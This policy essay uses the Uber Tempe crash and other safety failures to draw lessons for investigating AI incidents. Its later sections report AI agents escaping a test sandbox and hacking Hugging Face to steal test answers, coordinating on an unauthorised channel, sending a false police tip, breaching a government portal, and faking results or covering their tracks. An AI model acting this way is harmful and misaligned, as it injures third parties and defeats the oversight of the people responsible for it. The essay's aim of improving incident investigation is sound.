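| The cars' failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
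| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Ten years later, one company has nearly driven 275 million miles, the smallest of the figures for deaths. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. At the rate Waymo (2026) gave that month, more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July. It did most of this driving as a commercial taxi service, so the public was riding in the cars and walking in front of them before this evidence was available.

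There were also deaths during those miles. On 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco. It killed a person in one of them and pushed that car into an empty, stationary Waymo. Fatal crashes are so few that including or excluding one like this matters a great deal. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its comparison and reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would typically produce nine, that rate would still be about 85% lower than the average driver's.

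A 2026 report from Hunter College and Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objected that the ratio rested on three crashes and would fall to about 1 without the one in San Francisco. Three crashes are far too few to compare Waymo with a more careful group of drivers.

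Lesser harms are much easier to measure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. But in Austin, where the sample was small, it found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

### What a software update does to the evidence

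Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. But developers change their software all the time, and they should, since the purpose of testing is to find faults and fix them. LaCelle and Hill (2021), in *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*, pointed out that after an update, earlier miles "may no longer indicate safety quality", whether driven on a road or in simulation. They blamed this partly on software that learns from data, because its makers can't easily tell what else an update has changed.

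RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer released new software monthly and counted only the miles driven on the current version, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven on earlier software is too strict, because a change to how a car parks probably does not affect how it brakes for pedestrians at 45 mph. But showing that it doesn't requires more verification. This is harder when a developer retrains the object-recognition network, because the change might affect every scene the car encounters. Waymo says it judges readiness separately for each candidate software release and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

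### Simulation, track tests and proof

Simulation solves part of the problem because a developer can run every new version through the same thousands of scenes overnight. It can also present rare dangers far more often than they occur on the road. For example, a pedestrian might step out between junctions in half the scenes, across a range of walking speeds and lighting conditions. However, the results depend on the accuracy of the simulated sensors and the choice of scenes, and engineers tend to choose scenes with dangers they already anticipate.

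Track tests use real brakes and sensors, so they can expose errors in the simulation. But a team can stage perhaps a few dozen a day, and the test dummies move more predictably than people do.

In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a design must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Uber's team could have written the rule "changing an object's label never deletes its past positions" and checked the tracking software against it. The 2018 software broke that rule by design, so writing it down might have revealed the fault. But no proof could have established that the software would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night, because nobody can specify mathematically what every such person looks like to a lidar.

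A developer therefore needs several methods of verification and an argument connecting them. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even then, so they recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. All of this costs money and delays a launch, and a developer that skips it usually suffers no harm for a long time. A widely publicized death could change that by leading governments to require the work or by persuading companies that skipping it is too risky.

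### When attention becomes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), examined what governments did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters focusing events because they suddenly make the public and officials pay attention to a problem. According to the summary of the book in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, more news coverage and damage generally went with more attention to the problems a disaster had revealed.

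A disaster can draw attention without leading to new policy. Earthquakes and hurricanes both destroy buildings, but in the United States seismologists and engineers had long campaigned for buildings that could withstand earthquakes, while no comparable group campaigned about hurricanes. Congress responded to hurricanes mostly with relief money. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 had a larger effect. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade, and the next year it passed a law that also phased in double hulls for tankers. Double hulls had been proposed long before, but their supporters didn't have enough votes until the spill.

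Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) sets out conditions for this kind of change, including media attention, a problem that matters to a large part of the public, groups that campaign on it, and existing policy ideas. The attacks of 11 September 2001 met all of them. Specialists were already familiar with the threat of terrorism and had already proposed many of the measures that followed, though some of the changes to cockpit security were new.

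Attention to a disaster fades partly because another disaster draws it away. Birkland found that the national focus on homeland security after 2001 drew attention away from natural hazards, and that this weakened the government's response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 more than federalism or policy design did. Distance also reduces attention. Birkland noted that outside California, professionals know about the danger of earthquakes, but the public is much less aware of it. The companies that would have to pay for a new rule stay interested long after news coverage ends.

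Tempe met some of Birkland's conditions. The crash made news around the world, and a policy was ready, since NHTSA had planned in 2016 to make a safety assessment compulsory and the House had passed a version of that requirement in 2017. But few Americans lived near a test route or could easily picture themselves as the next victim of a prototype. Safety groups campaigned, but the industry had much more money and could plausibly promise to save lives. Pennsylvania was different because Uber was about to resume testing there and a state task force could write guidance without waiting for Congress.

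### What rocket failures teach

A company might change its practices even if no government forces it to. The best evidence comes from space launches, where failures are expensive and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai studied organisations that launch rockets, satellites and shuttles into orbit, and related each organisation's performance to its earlier successes and failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. The University of Colorado Denver's announcement, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), made the stronger claim that organisations that "fail spectacularly" often do better in the long run.

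The space shuttle is an example. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of *Atlantis* during launch and struck a booster. The shuttle came home safely, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 foam struck the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. No one investigated thoroughly until after that accident. Within months a commission had gone through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

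The physical fault was much the same on both flights, but only one of them led to a large investigation. Big failures may therefore teach more mainly because people investigate them more thoroughly. If so, a company could learn almost as much from a small failure if it investigated it. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen himself suggests learning from smaller, cheaper mistakes. Uber had 37 crashes and incidents to learn from before Herzberg died, and one of its managers complained that the company was slow to investigate them.

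The comparison with rockets has limits. A launch company whose rocket explodes loses the rocket, the satellite and perhaps its next customer, so it has a strong reason to find the cause. A car company whose test vehicle hits a stranger loses much less. Rockets also tend to fail within minutes of launch and leave detailed data, whereas a badly supervised operator may work hundreds of shifts before a crash. And launch companies that didn't learn from their failures may have gone out of business, which would make the industry seem better at learning than it is.

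### The visible fault and the general remedy

A sceptic would say that after a disaster, companies fix the fault everyone has seen, because leaving it would be indefensible, but put off expensive general measures until the law, the courts or customers force them to act.

This can happen without bad intent. A repair has a known cost and an obvious benefit. A programme that looks for unknown faults costs more, delays the product, and succeeds by preventing accidents that nobody hears about. A rival that skips it gets to market first. Under these pressures, even a manager who sincerely believes in the programme can postpone it every quarter.

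Uber's record only partly supports the sceptical view that companies just patch the faults an incident exposes. It repaired the visible faults, but it also took general measures that no court or regulator had ordered, such as setting up a separate safety department. Aurora later postponed a driverless launch while it finished its safety case. However, both companies had investors and business partners who might have left after another death, and that pressure may partly explain these steps.

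Other fields offer useful evidence, especially cases in which an incident did lead to expensive verification. It seems likely to matter who bore the losses from the failure, whether a method for preventing it was already available, and whether a regulator could make companies use it.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that his computer was getting some divisions wrong. The fault was in the Pentium, Intel's newest processor. To divide quickly, the chip looked up values in a built-in table, and five of the entries it could reach contained zero by mistake. Most divisions didn't use those entries, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

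Intel had found the error in its own tests that summer and had planned to correct it in later chips without telling customers. After Nicely's finding spread online that autumn, Intel said a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years, and offered replacements only to people who could show they needed one. On 12 December IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, stopped shipping them and said a heavy user might see an error every 24 days. Eight days later Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. It took a charge of $475 million, in a year when its net income was about $2.3 billion.

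Nobody died because of the Pentium division bug, and as far as anyone knows it did very little harm, but it helped bring about a lasting change in how the chip industry checks its products. Computer scientists had been developing ways to prove circuits correct, known as formal verification, since the early 1980s. Arithmetic suited these methods unusually well because mathematics already defines the right answer to a division. In 1995 Intel's rival AMD worked with outside logicians on a machine-checked proof of the division method in its next processor. Intel used formal verification on a large scale for the Pentium 4, released in 2000, and found more than 100 logic errors with it. By 2009 Intel's engineers were reporting that proof had largely replaced testing as the main way to check the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations.

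The Pentium division bug was only part of the reason chipmakers adopted formal verification. Chips were becoming too complicated to test by running examples, and Intel already had people working on formal methods, so the industry would probably have made the change later anyway. But the bug cost Intel $475 million, a figure its managers could compare with the salaries of a verification team. AMD's managers could make the same comparison without having borne the loss.

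Proof also spread first to the kind of circuit that had failed, much as the sceptic would predict. In 2011 Intel estimated that a flaw in a support chip, whose connections to hard drives could degrade with age, would cost it $700 million. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, ways of stealing secrets from processors by observing the side effects of their work. The affected chips calculated correctly, but their specifications had not ruled out leaking information in that way.

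No regulator was involved in the change. Customers could tell whether their chip was faulty by doing one division, and could demand a new one.

### The 737 MAX and the 2020 certification law

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both planes had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In each crash, MCAS relied on one sensor that gave false readings, and it kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

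Boeing could have prevented this with established methods. Aircraft engineers have long worked through what happens when each part fails, and they ordinarily used a second sensor as a check. The version of MCAS on Boeing's own military tanker compared two sensors. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would promptly recognise and correct an MCAS error, but had never simulated the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Uber made much the same mistake in Tempe when it relied on a person as a safeguard without testing whether that person could do the job.

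The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every airliner design before it carries passengers, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, two days after China did.

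The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months and directly cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA a say over which company employees may do certification work on its behalf, and directs the agency to require aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. The FAA issued that requirement in 2024, whereas the NTSB could only recommend such a system to Uber.

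Even here the pressure weakened with time. The 2020 law set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a modern system for alerting the crew. In December 2022, with Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10 about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. The fault came from the factory, while the 2020 law had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs.

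### Tempe beside the other two

| | Pentium, 1994 | 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Tempe, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | None | 346 | 1 |
| Cost to the company | $475 million | Roughly $20 billion | An undisclosed settlement and nine months without self-driving tests |
| Method already available | Yes, for arithmetic | Yes | Yes for supervising operators; only in part for checking the software |
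| A regulator that could compel it | None | The FAA, before any sale | NHTSA and Arizona had powers, but required no review before tests |
| What followed | Proof became routine for parts of chip design | New federal law and a rule on safety management | Better testing at Uber, and few new duties on anyone else |

Herzberg's family and Rafaela Vasquez suffered far more from the crash in Tempe than Uber did. The company faced no criminal charge and no recall. Its customers also had little reason to leave, because its test cars had stopped carrying passengers months earlier and the person killed was a pedestrian. Pedestrians had no purchases to withhold from Uber, whereas IBM could refuse to ship computers with Intel's Pentium chip. The crash hurt the prospects of ATG, Uber's self-driving division, which Uber sold in early 2021. By then, ATG had also lost a great deal of money for unrelated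 reasons.

Uber already had ways to back up a lone operator, and it adopted them within nine months of the crash. There was no comparable method for showing that software would recognise every pedestrian. Simulation and track tests could help, but no standard specified how much of either was enough, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, still does not.

The lack of any federal review before testing may have mattered most for the rest of the industry. Congress could strengthen the FAA's existing approval process, but for self-driving cars it would have had to create one, or at least require safety reports from companies that did not want to file them.

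Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly when they were chosen with their outcomes known. They do suggest that a company need not be forced to adopt costly verification when customers can make it pay for a failure and a verification method is ready, as at Intel. They also suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to what will follow, since a harmless arithmetic error changed chip design more than Herzberg's death changed the federal regulation of test cars.

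### The incidents nobody remembers

All three incidents are famous, which biases the comparison, because people are more likely to remember an incident that changed an industry than one that didn't. Suppose 100 serious incidents occur and 5 lead to costly verification. If later writers remember all 5 and only 3 of the other 95, they will conclude that a serious incident leads to costly verification more than 60% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

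Forgotten incidents are easy to find. In March 2017, a year before Herzberg died, another car failed to give way to one of Uber's self-driving Volvos in Tempe and knocked it onto its side. Uber suspended testing, resumed within days, and removed the second operator that autumn. The foam strike on *Atlantis* would be just as obscure if *Columbia* had landed safely. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, but without a second crash it might have led to a software update for the MAX and no new law.

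Some researchers deliberately include the failures that changed little. *Policy change in aviation security, Canada and the United States, 1985-2005* (2007) examined why some attacks on aviation changed policy greatly and others hardly at all. It attributed most of the difference in how dangerous the public thought an attack was to the attack's size, its target, who carried it out and how ingenious it was. It then graded the policy response by whether it adjusted an existing rule, introduced a new kind of rule or changed the policy's aim. On such a scale, Pennsylvania's guidance was a new kind of rule for that state, while Arizona's policy hardly changed.

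This problem affects Madsen and Desai's evidence less. Rocket launches are hard to hide, so both successes and failures are recorded, whether or not anyone finds them interesting. No similar record exists for self-driving tests before 2021, when NHTSA began collecting crash reports from every company it named in its order.

Researchers could start a fair study from those reports. They would choose incidents by severity, before learning what followed, and track each one for perhaps three years, recording whether the company added staff or equipment to its tests, how much it spent on verification, and whether any government changed its rules. They would also track similar companies that had no such incident over the same period, since everyone may have been improving anyway. A study limited to crashes would leave out near misses, such as a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting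 a child, so companies would have to report some of those as well.

Such a study could also correct the opposite error, where a company spends heavily on testing after an incident that never reaches the news and outsiders do not know that the incident led to the spending. Companies hold most of the records that would reveal this, including testing budgets, operator reports and decisions to halt a drive, and they have no general duty to publish them.

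## What the case implies for investigating AI incidents

Most of what people outside Uber know about the Tempe crash comes from the NTSB's inquiry. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems, and researchers and politicians began calling for similar inquiries into AI. Parts of the Tempe inquiry worked well and others badly, and several depended on things an AI incident may lack, such as a damaged vehicle and a known time and place.

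### How the NTSB ran the Tempe inquiry

The NTSB heard about the crash on 19 March 2018, the day after it happened, and sent specialists in roads, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. The quick notice helped preserve evidence. For instance, police still had the Volvo four nights later, when they tested how far ahead a person was visible. Police respond to a death on a public street whether or not the company reports it, so the notice did not depend on Uber's honesty.

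The NTSB made Volvo, Uber's self-driving division (ATG) and Arizona's transport department parties to the investigation. Companies become parties because they may hold information that investigators need, as SlashGear's *What Does NTSB Stand For* explains. Volvo, for instance, could simulate what its emergency braking would have done. But all the parties had reputations to protect, and neither the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, nor Elaine Herzberg's family was a party.

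A party can also withhold information. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. But it had studied the same hazard in the military version of the aircraft. The NTSB can expel a party that breaks its rules, as it did in April 2018 when Tesla published details of another crash too early. The agency then loses some of the company's help.

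Uber supplied the sensor logs and a playback of what its software had detected. Without them, nobody could have known that the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg. Investigators could check parts of the story against evidence from other sources, including the streaming service's records and the damage to the car. They had much less outside evidence for checking Uber's account of its own management. Robbie Miller's warning email, which was hard to reconcile with Uber's crash list, reached the public through a news site.

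In November 2019 the NTSB opened a public docket of more than 400 pages. Marc Green used the NTSB's evidence to dispute its ranking of the causes, and Carl Macrae used its files to build a different account of how Uber had failed. They would have had little evidence to use if the NTSB had published only its conclusions.

The NTSB took 20 months to publish its final report, within its usual range of 12 to 24. By then Uber had been testing again for almost a year, and a prosecutor had cleared the company. A preliminary report in May 2018 made the delay less harmful. In it, the NTSB disclosed that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, so other developers could check their own cars for the same problem within about ten weeks of the crash.

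Federal rules describe NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". This rule and the bar on using NTSB reports in civil suits are meant to let companies speak openly. The bar probably made little difference in Tempe because Uber settled so quickly. It does not extend to criminal cases, so Vasquez, whom a grand jury later indicted, most needed protection when talking to investigators. The Board does not assign fault, but it named her conduct as the probable cause, which most readers would take as blame.

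The inquiry did much more to establish what had happened than to change what governments did, since NHTSA and Arizona did not adopt its recommendations.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI incident that prompted most of the recent proposals began on 9 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes how the models found an unknown software flaw, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

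The car in the Tempe crash was known from the start to be Uber's, whereas OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

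Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

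Laws that set reporting deadlines usually count from when the company discovers the incident. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and told the police a week or two later, so a 15-day deadline would have changed little. For investigators to be notified within a day, as the NTSB was after the Tempe crash, a developer would have to monitor its agents closely enough to notice quickly when they do something nobody asked for.

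### Logs, retired models and behaviour that may not repeat

Someone investigating an incident involving an AI agent needs the equivalent of Uber's sensor logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of evidence: records of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer usually holds most of this. Congressman Greg Casar complained to OpenAI that it had "failed to release the logs" of the July incidents when he asked for them. Uber also held its own logs, but the NTSB could have subpoenaed them.

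Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, which investigators could compare with OpenAI's account. Many incidents have no second source. If an agent deletes a file on its developer's network and then reports that the file never existed, the only evidence may be a log that the agent could edit. Developers can reduce this risk by sending a record of each action to a system the agent cannot reach. In October 2026, US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers tamper-resistant logs, preservation of evidence and root-cause analysis.

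Investigators may also lose access to the model itself, whereas the police kept Uber's Volvo and could drive it again. As quoted by readers on the online forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* found that OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so the outside investigators could not question it. A developer can have good reasons to switch off a model that has just hacked another company, but it can do so without deleting the model. Storing a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, costs very little compared with training it. A preservation rule could require the developer to keep that copy offline until the inquiry ends, along with the instructions and tools the model had at the time of the incident.

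Even with the right model, investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did. A language model typically chooses each word partly at random, and a small early difference can lead an agent to act differently later. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment in one run out of 1,000. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once, by the same arithmetic that RAND applied to test miles. With only 300 runs, they would have a 74% chance of missing it. If each run took as long as the attack on Hugging Face, 3,000 runs would take about 20 years of running time, though investigators could finish sooner by paying for enough computers to run many copies at once.

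The NTSB had an easier job because the Volvo's log recorded the relevant predictions and braking decisions. An AI agent's log may include its written reasoning, but that reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though that would still be much faster than the Tempe investigation.

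The speed of an investigation matters more with AI because developers replace their models quickly. By 9 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack began, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) was writing to OpenAI about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which he said was reportedly harder to audit. An inquiry that started in July 2026 and took as long as the one in Tempe would end in March 2028. By then, its findings about one model's training might be mainly of historical interest, though findings about a company's monitoring or management could still apply.

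### Harm spread over many people

The NTSB investigates individual events, but some AI harms are spread across many separate cases. A chatbot might, for example, give dangerous advice about a common medicine in one conversation out of 100,000. Over 100 million conversations it would do so 1,000 times, but each patient or doctor would see only one mistake and might blame the patient. No single case would look serious enough to investigate, and only someone who could compare the cases would see the pattern.

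*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on whether a case like this is one incident or many. It cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users and doctors therefore need somewhere to send complaints. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed requiring companies to report incidents and letting any member of the public report them too.

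Besides investigating individual accidents, the NTSB publishes safety studies that look for patterns across many accidents, a method suited to diffuse harm. An AI board could study complaints the same way, but it would need usage figures from the developer to tell whether 50 complaints reflected a high failure rate or heavy use.

### Trade secrets and a public docket

A public docket poses serious risks for AI developers. The docket on the Uber crash described decisions in the company's braking software, but Uber did not have to publish its code. Other people could use full transcripts of an agent's attack to repeat it, and details of how a company trains its models would help competitors. The logs may also contain conversations with users who never agreed to have them published.

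Federal law generally bars the NTSB from publishing trade secrets, but the Board can do so after notifying the owner if public health or safety requires it. The Board makes that decision, whereas in most AI inquiries the company under investigation does.

Removing the obviously sensitive material may not be enough. Federal law also forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, so for a crash that killed 15 people in Louisville, Kentucky, it published images derived from the audio. People then used AI to reconstruct the sound from the images. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that the agency temporarily took down public documents from thousands of investigations in May 2026. An AI board would have to expect similar attempts to recover withheld material from anything it released. It might do better to publish a detailed summary and let approved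 researchers read the full logs in a secure room.

### What the reporting laws require

No general AI law in California, New York or the European Union guarantees an independent investigation. Under these laws, the company first reports an incident to the government, and the laws' definitions determine which incidents the government hears about.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
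| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | With the Act's rules on high-risk systems |
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable models | Large developers of such models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
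| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California | Not covered |

Sidhu and colleagues write that California's term includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

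California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by the AI policy institute GovAI. If the law doesn't require a company to report that its models hacked another company, regulators will miss most of the warnings that come before a disaster. A rule that required reports only after a death or injury would have covered Herzberg's death but probably few of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

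The European definition is broader in that it includes breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, but it too applies only after harm has occurred. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while general-purpose models like OpenAI's fall under separate duties in the same Act. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers must investigate their incidents but that no specific rule requires them to report their findings. A regulator could therefore learn of an incident without learning its cause.

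In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Voluntary guidance from federal agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice visa form but could not load it, and instead submitted incomplete applications on the real State Department website 20 times in May and August. Nobody processed the applications, so Anthropic would have had little to report under a law that requires disclosure only after serious harm.

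The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies a way to share them. This part comes closest to what was needed before the Tempe crash, because Uber's operators had regularly encountered jaywalkers long before it. But companies can ignore voluntary guidance, and Congress might remove the compulsory state rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The effect on incident reporting would depend on what Congress put in place of those laws.

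### Britain's inspectors

Britain has created something close to an NTSB for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. The inspectors aim to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability, and they can enter premises and demand information. Their work depends on the rest of the Act, which is not yet fully in force.

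It is unclear whether the inspectors' remit would have covered Uber's prototype, since no government had authorised it to drive itself. The inspectors are also institutionally less independent than the NTSB. The transport secretary appoints them and is responsible for authorising the vehicles, so an inspector might have to criticise a decision by their own department. British air accident investigators work within the same department and have a good reputation, which suggests that the arrangement can work if ministers do not interfere.

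Outside transport, Britain has no comparable inspectors for AI. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of an incident-reporting system a "concerning gap" in the government's plans. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, that would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. For now the compact is a diplomatic proposal that imposes no duty on any company.

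### Investigators whom the companies invite

With no public investigator for the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They studied how the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, less than seven weeks after the attack began.

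The outside investigation was fast, and the investigators knew far more about AI models than most government staff would. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covered what came before and after. The outside investigators were therefore well placed to explain what the agents did that week, but not why the company had tested them in that environment or why it took so long to notice. The inquiries that Cruise commissioned after its 2023 crash similarly left out the company's safety culture.

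METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. That assurance is useful, but readers have to take METR's word for it. One critic on LessWrong blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and wanted the company to accept "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

The two largest American developers have since made longer-term arrangements with outside organisations. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

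An evaluator already inside a company can notice problems before they become incidents, whereas the NTSB arrives after an accident. At Uber, such a person might have asked in late 2017 how often anyone watched the operators' video. The evaluator's work can still be useful despite the redactions. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR said that examples missing from the public version had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring. Readers learned METR's judgement but could not check it against the examples.

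However, both companies chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them. An evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if it needs the company's goodwill to get its next contract, and a developer with something to hide can decline to invite anyone. OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Outsiders cannot tell how many it left out. An independent board with subpoena power would not need the company's consent, though it would probably still need to borrow staff from groups like METR.

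### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Several groups had proposed a public investigator before the summer of 2026. CSET's 2024 paper recommended an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and issue evidence-based safety recommendations, much as the NTSB does. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared advanced AI with civil nuclear power and aviation. It went further than CSET by proposing that developers notify a government agency of incidents, and that the agency then help change the developers' safety procedures.

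The Hugging Face incident prompted more calls for investigation. A coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that legal experts wanted a permanent federal investigative agency. GovAI recommended independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and follow-up to make sure companies fix what failed.

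Congress has started to respond. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting" (*Congress moves at tech pace*). In November, another bipartisan bill proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The United States has tried a board of this kind before. President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it published reviews of several major hacks, but it had no power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress created the NTSB by law, so it would be much harder for one administration to shut it down during an inquiry.

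### The case against a board

One objection is that AI incidents are too few and too different from one another. In *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board*, the political scientist Roger Pielke attributes part of the NTSB's success to its focus on transport, so he would exclude pandemics and chemical spills from his proposed board for natural disasters. NTSB investigators could compare Vasquez's inattention with decades of research on pilots and air traffic controllers. A board that investigated a hacking agent one month and a biased hiring program the next might never build that kind of knowledge.

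Incidents involving agents, at least, no longer seem so rare. In May 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. Most were not disasters, but they are similar enough to compare. The objection is a good reason to give a board a narrow remit at first, perhaps limited to agents that evade their developers' controls, and to leave medical devices and cars to the agencies that already know them.

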